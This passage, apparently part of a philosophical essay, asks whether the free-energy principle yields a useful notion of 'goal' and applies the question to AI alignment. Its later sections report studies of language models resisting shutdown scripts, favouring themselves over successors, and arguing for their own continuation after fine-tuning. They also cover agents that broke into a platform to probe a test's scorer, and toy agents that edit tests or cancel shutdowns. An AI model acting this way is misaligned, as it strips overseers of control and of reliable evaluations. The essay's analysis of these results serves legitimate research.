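A system is operationally closed if each of its processes enables, and is enabled by, at least one other process in the system. In a simplified cell, for example, metabolism produces the membrane, the membrane allows controlled exchange with the surroundings, and this exchange supplies metabolism and helps maintain the membrane. The processes are precarious if each tends to stop when the others don't keep it going.

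They then list four processes for a pebble on a beach: the flow of water, the presence of other hard objects, the pebble's movement, and its wear. The water carries the pebble, and the water, hard objects and movement all contribute to the wear. But the wear doesn't enable any of the other processes, and nothing in the list enables the flow of water, so the processes don't form a loop.

One could object that this compares the wrong things, since erosion shapes a pebble but doesn't keep it in existence. Van Es and Kirchhoff acknowledge that the two cases look different, because they list internal processes for the cell but not for the pebble. They reply that this is the difference the criterion identifies. Their reply seems right, because the chemical bonds that hold a pebble together don't need to be renewed every few minutes.

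A candle flame is a more awkward case for their account. Burning gives off heat, the heat melts the wax and turns it into vapour, and the vapour burns. Each process enables the next, and all stop if one does. Van Es and Kirchhoff also expect a closed network to generate its own boundary, but a flame arguably does that too, since it heats the surrounding vapour to the point of ignition. Di Paolo's adaptivity criterion would exclude the flame, which does nothing about an approaching draught. Requiring both autonomy and adaptivity therefore helps, and the designs for artificial agents that Kiverstein and colleagues discuss require both.

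van Es and Kirchhoff also try to express autonomy in the mathematics of the free-energy principle, and they are frank about how far they get. They give each process its own Markov blanket and put a larger blanket around the whole network. But a beach is also a blanketed collection of blanketed pebbles. They then suggest that processes which enable one another are tightly coupled, so that each makes the other's sensory states predictable. Coupling runs in both directions, however, whereas one process may enable another without getting anything back directly. And two coupled processes may just as well be disrupting each other.

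Van Es and Kirchhoff's treatment of precariousness has a different fault. If one process stops, it leaves its usual range of states. The processes that depend on it then receive sensory states of high surprisal, which should push them towards stopping too, and so on through the whole network. Some networks would collapse in this way, but organisms often survive the loss of a process because another can take over. Van Es and Kirchhoff conclude that the principle can reproduce a limited version of autonomy. The distinction between agents and things like stones and pendulums comes from enactivism, and the mathematics doesn't yet fully express it.

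Still, unlike frequencies, autonomy gives an organism a target that its usual condition can fall short of. A bacterium that swims into poison is doing badly, even if it has been swimming in weak poison all its life, because the poison damages the processes that keep it going. Kiverstein and colleagues say that this standard is part of the organism's organization and doesn't depend on an observer's perspective.

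Metabolic autonomy gives a system only one goal, staying alive, and many goals have little to do with that. Pacific salmon swim upriver to spawn and then die, and people write poems. Enactivists have therefore extended autonomy from metabolism to behaviour with the idea of sensorimotor autonomy, in which patterns of perceiving and acting sustain themselves. Someone who runs every morning stays fit enough to enjoy running and so keeps doing it, but after a few idle months they may lose both the fitness and the habit.

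Building a robot that produces and repairs its own body has proved difficult, so researchers have tried to build robots whose behaviour sustains itself instead. Kiverstein and colleagues hope that active inference can model such patterns of behaviour, and that these patterns could give artificial agents values and goals of their own. But a pattern may sustain itself without being good for anything. Smoking sustains itself very effectively, and a smoker who goes without a cigarette is failing by the standard of that habit alone, though many smokers would consider it a success. If they are right, their goal of giving up must have some source other than the habit.

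### Working backwards from a goal

*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) gives the most explicit treatment of goals, distinguishing three kinds of behaviour. In reactive behaviour, a system selects an action based on its present situation, for instance by looking it up in a table. In sentient behaviour, as the paper uses the term, the system selects actions by predicting their consequences and scoring them by expected free energy. In intentional behaviour, it also has an intended end state, which may be many steps away, and plans backwards from it. The paper places thermostats in the first group and suggests that insects might belong in the second and mammals in the third.

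The Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles they use, shows what planning backwards adds. It has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With four disks there are 81 positions, and the shortest solution takes 15 moves.

Suppose an agent prefers the finished stack, is indifferent between all other positions, and looks three moves ahead. At the start, none of the sequences it considers reaches the finished stack, so it scores them all equally and its preference doesn't help it choose. If it looked 15 moves ahead, it would find the solution, but it would have to search several million sequences. An agent that plans backwards labels the finished position 0, every position one move away 1, and so on until it has labelled all 81. The starting position gets 15, and from there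 the agent only has to keep moving to a position with a lower number.

In the version by Friston and colleagues, the agent's intended states constrain its expected free energy, so it avoids states from which it can't make progress. They compared agents with and without intended states on the Tower of Hanoi and on navigating a grid, and report that effective behaviour emerged quickly and efficiently when the agents planned backwards. They also simulated the cultured neurons that had appeared to learn *Pong*. Their analysis suggests that such cultures may show sentient but not intentional behaviour.

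Friston and colleagues also claim that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, can explain neither sentient nor intentional behaviour. Whether this is true depends on which kind of reinforcement learning they mean. They define reactive behaviour by the model-free kind, which learns what to do in each situation without predicting consequences. Other kinds do predict consequences, and Friston and colleagues say their approach differs from these in defining the goal as a state in the agent's model of the world rather than as a reward. A commentator on LessWrong, writing alongside the abstract, expects the labels to annoy people because even advanced reinforcement learning counts as "reactive" while quite primitive active inference counts as "sentient", and advises readers to look at how the systems work instead.

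Two systems can behave the same way but work differently. Once a planning agent has labelled the 81 positions of the four-disc Tower of Hanoi, an engineer could list the best move from each one and give the list to a second machine. That machine would solve the puzzle in the same 15 moves, but it would be reactive because it would look up its actions in a table. The engineer could tell the two apart by making the other empty peg the goal. The planning agent can label the positions again from the new goal, while the second machine would keep working towards the old one.

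The intended state in these models is a goal in a strong sense, because the agent can fail to reach it and can choose among plans for reaching it. An agent that has never solved the puzzle has never been in the finished position, so the goal can't be a summary of its past. Friston and colleagues argue that intentions are precise by stipulation, since nobody can form one without specifying fairly exactly what is to happen, though in their simulations the researchers specified the intended state.

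### Where the lines disagree

The table applies the five proposals to five things. Where a proposal's proponents have not classified a thing themselves, the entry applies their definition to it.

| | Strange particle | Adaptive active inference | Counterfactual inference | Precarious autonomy | Reactive, sentient or intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | no | no | no | no | none of these |
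| Pendulums | no | no | no | no | none of these |
| Thermostat | yes, unless the switch feeds back | depends on the model | no | no | reactive |
| Bacterium | no, if swimming uses internal fuel | yes | no | yes | reactive or sentient, depending on the model |
| Person | yes | yes | yes | yes | intentional |

Each of the five criteria is enough to rule out attributing goals to stones and pendulums, and people qualify as agents under all of them. The criteria give different results for the thermostat and the bacterium because they depend on different properties. Strangeness depends on which parts of a system influence which, and autonomy depends on whether the system has to keep rebuilding itself. The other three depend on how a system arrives at its actions, which for simple systems can vary with the model someone chooses.

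The five criteria don't form a hierarchy either. The simpler thermostat is strange without being alive, and the bacterium is autonomous without considering alternatives. Autonomy is the most useful criterion for a biologist who wants to know whether an animal's surroundings harm it, while someone who wants to predict what the animal will do when its usual route is blocked needs to know whether it plans. Neither can learn this from the fact that the animal persists. The stone isn't an agent under any of the five criteria, although it may well outlast everything else in the table.

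## What alignment arguments need from the word "goal"

Research on AI alignment tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of the worry behind it is that a system might end up with a goal its developers did not intend and be capable enough to pursue it against their wishes. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) and Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) are two well-known statements of this worry. Their arguments need "goal" to mean something quite demanding. If the free-energy principle attributes goals to every persisting system, it attributes them to AI systems too, but it supplies a main premise of these arguments only if they are goals in that demanding sense.

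*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) lists the six properties Ngo uses to characterize a goal-directed system: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. Roughly, such a system understands that it is part of the world, considers many plans, and judges them by their outcomes, including distant ones. It acts as a unit on the plan it judges best, and changes the plan when circumstances change. Carlsmith is also concerned with systems that plan using a model of the world, and he argues that many different objectives would give them a reason to seek power.

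### What a goal has to do

Alignment arguments depend on some systems lacking goals. If an inspector can examine only one of two systems, a property that both have can't help her choose which. Ngo's properties come in degrees, but a pocket calculator has almost none of them. Self-evidencing doesn't separate systems this way, because Hohwy attributes it to everything that organizes itself. He could add that some systems do it more elaborately than others, but then the inspector should look for whatever makes it more elaborate.

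The arguments also have to distinguish one goal from another, because the danger is that a system has the wrong one. Suppose a company trains a coding agent on 10,000 exercises, each with an automatic test. In 9,700 of them the agent's program is correct and passes, in 290 it is wrong and fails, and in 10 it is wrong but passes because the test misses the bug. The company wants to know whether the agent's goal is to write correct programs or to pass tests. An agent with the first goal should count both kinds of wrong program as equally bad, while an agent with the second should count the 10 wrong programs that pass as being as good as the 9,700 correct ones. But if surprisal measures dislike, a wrong program that passes (6.9) is worse than a wrong program that fails (3.5) because it happened less often, which matches neither goal.

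No method could show much about which goal the agent has from this record, since the two goals call for different behavior in only 10 exercises. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* illustrates the general difficulty with a mouse in a maze. The mouse may want cheese, this particular piece of cheese, or relief from hunger, and on an ordinary day it does the same thing in each case. Telling such goals apart requires changing the situation, and the company could do this by leaving the tests where the agent can edit them.

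So a goal also has to predict behaviour in new situations. An agent whose goal is to have the tests pass will probably edit them if that is easier than repairing the program. The agent never edited a test in the 10,000 exercises, so the surprisal of editing one, estimated from that record, is infinite. If we predict from the agent's characteristic states, we will expect it to leave the tests alone, whichever goal it has. The temperature records of the stone and the animal had the same weakness, since they matched until the room cooled. A defender may answer that the relevant probabilities come from the model the agent embodies rather than from its record. But then we have to find that model inside the agent, and knowing that the agent is self-evidencing doesn't help us find it.

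Finally, these arguments treat self-preservation as a means to other goals. An agent booking a holiday can't finish if someone switches it off halfway, so it has a reason to stay on whether or not it cares about itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such means instrumentally convergent, because they would help with a wide range of final goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines how much more is needed to show that agents would resist being switched off. An agent may have several goals, and some, such as respect for people's wishes, may conflict with staying on, so whether it resists depends on what its goals are and how much weight each has. To support fears of catastrophe, the argument must also cover situations in which the agent's own actions would lead to one, and a catastrophe would prevent the agent from achieving many of the goals it might have.

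Thorstad also discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Under Thornley's conditions, an agent stops anyone from pressing the button if it prefers the outcome it expects without a shutdown, and presses the button itself if it prefers the outcome it expects after one. One condition is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the button.

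Suppose an agent sorts parcels and wants as many as possible sorted by the end of the day. It has sorted 40 so far and will reach 100 if it stays on, but the total will stay at 40 if someone switches it off now. The chance that someone presses the off button is 30 per cent if the agent leaves it alone and 5 per cent if the agent blocks it. Leaving it alone gives 82 parcels on average and blocking it gives 97, so the agent blocks it. Now suppose the agent learns that a faster machine will take over after a shutdown and bring the total to 120. Leaving the button alone now gives 106 on average, blocking it gives 101, and pressing it gives 120, so the agent switches itself off even though its goal hasn't changed.

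Hohwy's analysis, by contrast, starts from what it is to exist. But the parcel agent exists in the same way on both days, so its existence can't explain why it blocks the button on one day and presses it on the other.

### What persists when an agent is deployed

The argument "it persists, so it acts to persist" also leaves open what "it" is. Suppose an airline uses a language-model agent to rebook passengers whose flights it has cancelled. "It" could be the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, which don't change while the agent works and last as long as somebody keeps a copy. It could be the process that a computer starts from those weights when a passenger writes in, which holds the conversation in memory and ends ten minutes later when the passenger has a new flight. Or it could be the airline's rebooking service, which has been running for three years, although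 engineers have replaced the weights four times.

The weights, the process and the service all persist for some period, though in very different ways, and an observer can draw a boundary around any of them, just as one burning fuse contains many Markov blankets. The weights last without doing anything, as a stone does. The process acts, but it typically ends once the passenger has a flight, so continuing after that would be a path of high surprisal. The service lasts because people maintain it, partly by retiring old models. If the service is the thing that acts to persist, then switching off a model can be part of how it does so.

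Applying the slogan to the weights, the process and the service leads to three different answers about whether the agent would resist being switched off. The weights can't resist, the process was about to end anyway, and the service may be better off without the old model. None of these answers depends on what the agent was trained to do.

Gardner and Baulin distinguish "agentic" systems, which seem to pursue goals, from "agential" ones, which produce and maintain themselves. They class agents built from language models as agentic and think that only organisms are currently agential. The airline's agent fits this division well, because engineers maintain it and it does nothing to renew its own weights.

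Language models respond differently to being replaced depending on whether the successor is described as a continuation of them. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models to judge software upgrades. Each model considered the same upgrade in two roles, as the system facing replacement and as the candidate to replace it. If it recommended the old system in one role and the new one in the other, its recommendation depended on its role rather than on the merits of the upgrade. Most of the models did this in more than 40 per cent of cases. Their answers emphasised the drawbacks of switching when they were the system in use and dismissed the same drawbacks when they were the candidate. More time to reason reduced the bias somewhat. The bias was also smaller when the researchers described the successor as a continuation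 of the model's self, and larger when they described the two as competitors. The model's weights are the same under every description, so their persistence can't explain this difference.

### Resistance that a sentence can remove

An experiment that Thorstad discusses provides the clearest evidence against predicting that a system will resist shutdown because it persists. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen language models fetch and solve mathematics problems one at a time. Partway through, the models received a message that fetching the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

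Then the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2 per cent. A team at Google DeepMind later tested three leading models with instructions that also explained how to allow the shutdown, by fetching the next problem. Resistance disappeared, and it also disappeared when the team told the models they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them.

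That last result resembles the parcel agent that learns about a faster machine, although it doesn't show that the models reasoned this way. Thorstad is also right to warn against drawing much from one study of one harmless task. But the point here requires only that the same model, with the same weights and the same kind of hardware, resisted under one instruction and complied under another. Anyone who predicted its behaviour from its persistence would have had to make the same prediction both times.

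Training can also produce self-preserving behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes further training a model on replies that treat its continued operation as worth preserving, citing losses such as unfinished work and accumulated knowledge of the user. In one test, the model played a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. It argued for its own continuation clearly enough that a judge scored it 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, though it neither refused nor deceived anyone. The model already persisted before this training, so the training examples explain its arguments better than its persistence does.

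Even a consistent preference for staying on may not amount to a goal. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a small model choose between "KEEP" and "STOP" in invented shutdown scenarios. It counts "KEEP" as shutdown avoidance within the benchmark, but says this doesn't demonstrate an objective, motive or intention of self-preservation. A model might choose "KEEP" because its training text contains many stories about machines that want to live, or because "KEEP" was listed first.

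### Two motives for one break-in

Sometimes investigators know what a system did and want to know what goal it was pursuing. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. METR judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answer keys.

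The two motives suggest different precautions. If agents want the answers, the people running the next test can store the answers on a computer without a network connection. If agents want to know how they are scored, they may look for the scorer even when there are no answers to steal, and telling them how the scoring works might help.

The free-energy principle could not have determined whether the agents preferred to know about the scorer or to have the answers. It would describe their path through the network and assign it a surprisal, but that number would be the same under either motive, so the principle permits describing the agents either way. To choose between the two descriptions, an investigator would ask what the agents would have done if the scorer's code had been public from the start, or if they had come across the answers on the way. Those situations may never have occurred,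 so the investigator can't answer either question from a record of characteristic states.

### Comparing an agent with a device

Researchers outside the free-energy literature have proposed tests of whether a system has a goal, and these tests can come out negative. One is to ask whether a goal explains the behaviour better than something simpler does. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two hypotheses about a system. If it is a device, a rule connects each input directly with an output. If it is an agent, it has a goal and mostly chooses the actions that best serve it. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

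$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{path})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

where *M*g is the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, averaged over the possible goals, and *M*d is their probability if it is a device, averaged over the possible rules.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle reacts to its last move and to whatever is in front of it, while under the agent hypothesis it heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device hypothesis won by about 19 nats, or odds of more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypothesis won by 6.85 nats, or about 940 to one. The triangle counted as an agent even when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon and only needed 36, because a simple rule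 would rarely have got it there. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall counted as a device, although someone might say it wanted to avoid walls.

The test also allows for an agent that changes its goal. One path led towards the magenta balloon and then turned off to the green one. The device hypothesis fitted this path better if the agent had to keep a single goal, but the agent hypothesis fitted better by 34 nats if the agent could occasionally switch.

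Orseau and colleagues apply the same reasoning informally to a falling stone. Newton's laws explain why it falls along a parabola, and saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't, so the stone is a device. A thermostat is a borderline case because "switch on the heating when it's cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo only reacted to the board, but it looks much more like an agent because "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

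The free-energy principle has no counterpart to the device hypothesis. It describes the stone as minimizing free energy but does not compare that description with an alternative that might fit better. Orseau and colleagues' test does make such a comparison, though its reliability depends on which agent and device hypotheses are included. They gave their agent four possible goals. If it had been pursuing a goal outside that list, such as exploring the corners of the grid, the test might well have classified it as a device.

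### Asking whether it would adapt

Kenton and colleagues object to judging a system only by what it actually does. If a rock happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, its behaviour looks ideal for stopping the water, but the rock would not change to fit a wider pipe. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would change how they act if their actions had different effects.

They illustrate this with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends only three times in four and slides the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so going right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time and going left gets it 30 per cent. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is on the left nine times in ten, the percentages swap, and a mouse that is after cheese should start going left. It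 should also switch if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four. A mouse that keeps going right after either change is following a habit rather than pursuing the cheese, even though the habit worked well before.

The mouse has to know about the change. A mouse that keeps going right on the first day may just not have found out, so Kenton and colleagues imagine repeating the situation until it has had time to learn. This makes the test slow, and for some systems the result depends on what is counted as part of the system. If a heater starts to cool the room instead of warming it, an ordinary thermostat still switches it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process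 that created it is an agent. Most programs trained with rewards are also not agents by this test once training ends, since only retraining would change how they act.

For the airline's agent, this adds another possible owner of the goals, the training process that shaped its weights. That process ended before the agent served its first passenger, so it isn't keeping itself in existence now, whatever direction it gave the agent. However, the airline can tell the agent that a button's function has changed, and a capable language model will probably use the button differently from then on. Such an agent can adapt to some changes with its weights frozen, which the thermostat can't do.

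This test addresses the need to predict behaviour in new situations. The coding agent that can suddenly edit its tests is in a situation like the mouse's, because an action now has an effect it didn't have before. What the agent does then is evidence about its goal, whereas its 10,000 earlier exercises provided hardly any.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. It measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. With *U* for the goal and π for the system's behaviour, the score is

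$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\ln \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\ln\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Each *D* is a decision, Pa*D* is the information available when the system makes it, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options. Π*U* is a set of model behaviours containing the most random behaviour for each possible level of success at *U*. The only assumptions in the model are therefore the system's goal and how good the system is at reaching it.

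Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model in the set also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its average log probability for the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, compared with ln ½ ≈ −0.69 for guessing at random. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest score for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random scores zero.

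MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect, so a stone scores zero. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* examines this result using a mouse whose maze contains a black hole in place of cheese. Whichever way the mouse turns, it ends up in the hole. If both turns have the same value, assuming that the mouse turns at random predicts its behavior as well as anything can, and it scores zero. But the paper argues that this verdict depends on how one formalizes what the mouse can affect. The example is relevant to the free-energy principle because being in the hole is highly characteristic of the mouse, even though the mouse did nothing to bring that about.

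The score can become as trivial as preferences taken from frequencies if the observer chooses the wrong goal. A system that always does the same thing in the same circumstances gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by looking for goals among the effects of actions rather than the actions themselves. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. One would have to score it on an effect of the text, such as whether the passenger ends up on a flight.

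It can also find the wrong goal. In one simulation, an agent had to reach the far side of a grid without falling off a cliff, and the researchers enlarged the target area from one square to four. The agent's score for the true goal fell, because a larger target is easier to reach by accident. But the score stayed high when the algorithm searched for the best-fitting goal. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its path better than the true goal did. Blocking those squares would distinguish the two goals. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that changing the environment, as in Kenton's test, may separate true goals from ones that fit only in the situations already observed.

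### Measurements on language models

Such measures assign a poor score to a system that wants something and is bad at getting it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c^*}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

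*R*π is the model's result, *R*π0 is the result of acting at random, and the maximum is over all behaviour that the model's abilities allow. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has random error. Suppose that two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, that the model could reach 16.8 given how well it measures, and that it actually reaches 15.9. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5.

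Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing it on the parts of the task separately. Every model took fewer measurements when it had to estimate heights in order to build something than when estimating heights was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but didn't. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to its full ability. Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, though they date from 2025 or earlier and newer models may be more goal-directed. The models ranked much the same from task to task, which suggests that the researchers were measuring something stable.

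These results concern only the goal in the prompt. A model may have learned other goals in training, such as keeping its answers short, and could score badly on the towers because it is pursuing one of those. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this. Goals that nobody wrote in the prompt may matter most for alignment.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked inside a model as well. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, find its way to a goal square on a grid. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key. It picked up the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. In another version, which had a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key.

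This is a small experiment on means and ends. An ideal planner that valued the key only as a means would ignore it when there was no door to open. Judging only by how often the model picked up the key when there was a door, one would predict that it always picks it up. The model behaved much more like the planner, but still had some tendency to pick up the useless key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than it did without a key on the grid.

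Arghal and colleagues also trained small classifiers, known as probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and some of the moves the model was about to make. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map. If the model turns left when the goal is on the right, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it has stopped pursuing the goal or has the goal in the wrong place on its map. A probe can distinguish the two because the researchers read the map from the model's activity, not from the turn the map is supposed to explain.

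### The best case for the principle

A defender of the free-energy principle can fairly object that the argument above compares a general principle with specific tests. The proper comparison is with a specific active inference model, which also yields goals that an experiment can check.

Suppose an agent has one step of work left on a report. A shutdown will interrupt the work with probability one half unless the agent first spends a step cancelling it. The agent's prior preference gives a finished report 0.9 and an unfinished one 0.1, so they score 0.11 and 2.30, where lower is better. The agent has nothing useful to learn, so only the expected score matters, and it scores the outcome at the end of its plan. If it looks one step ahead, cancelling scores 2.30 because the report is still unfinished, while working scores 1.20, so it works on the report. If it looks two steps ahead, it can cancel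 and then work, which scores 0.11, so it cancels the shutdown.

Another agent also looks two steps ahead, but it prefers not to interfere with the shutdown. It gives 0.8 to a report finished without interference, 0.15 to an unfinished report without interference, 0.04 to a report finished after cancelling the shutdown, and 0.01 to an unfinished report after cancelling. Working straight away now has the lower score, 1.06 compared with 3.22 for cancelling first, so this agent starts work and accepts the risk of a shutdown.

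These models meet all the requirements. They can attribute different goals to different agents, and a modeller can compare them with a device that has no goal. They make predictions about situations the agent has never been in. Self-preservation appears in one of them and is absent from the others, for reasons that anyone can inspect. They also have a natural way to express something like the difference between the motives in the Hugging Face attack. An agent that wants to know how the scorer works seeks information, and should lose interest once it has found out. An agent that wants the answers seeks a preferred outcome, and should keep going until it has them. (In practice the motives may overlap, since an agent may want to understand the scorer in order to get a better score.)

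But the three agents with the report could run on the same computer for the same length of time, with the same boundary around them. Whatever follows from persisting and having a boundary is therefore true of all three, yet only one cancels the shutdown. It differs from the others in how far it looks ahead and what it prefers, and the modeller specified both.

If we drop the free-energy principle and call −ln *P* the cost, every number in the example stays the same, and the agents are ordinary planners of the kind decision theorists have long studied. But without the preferences or the number of steps, we can't use the principle to predict what any of them will do. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that their account of intentional behaviour depends on such details. They write that planning backwards from a goal is apt only when one has precisely stated goals and knows how one state leads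 to another.

The principle may still have helped researchers arrive at such models, because it encourages them to treat perception and action together and to expect agents to look for information before they act. For an agent built on a language model, though, the hard part is then identifying its preferences. Nobody wrote down a prior preference for the airline's agent, and fitting one to its past conversations would bring back the problem of preferences that are only frequencies. The probes that found a map in GPT-OSS-20B suggest another approach, which is to look for whatever in the model ranks one outcome above another, then change the situation and see whether the agent follows that ranking.
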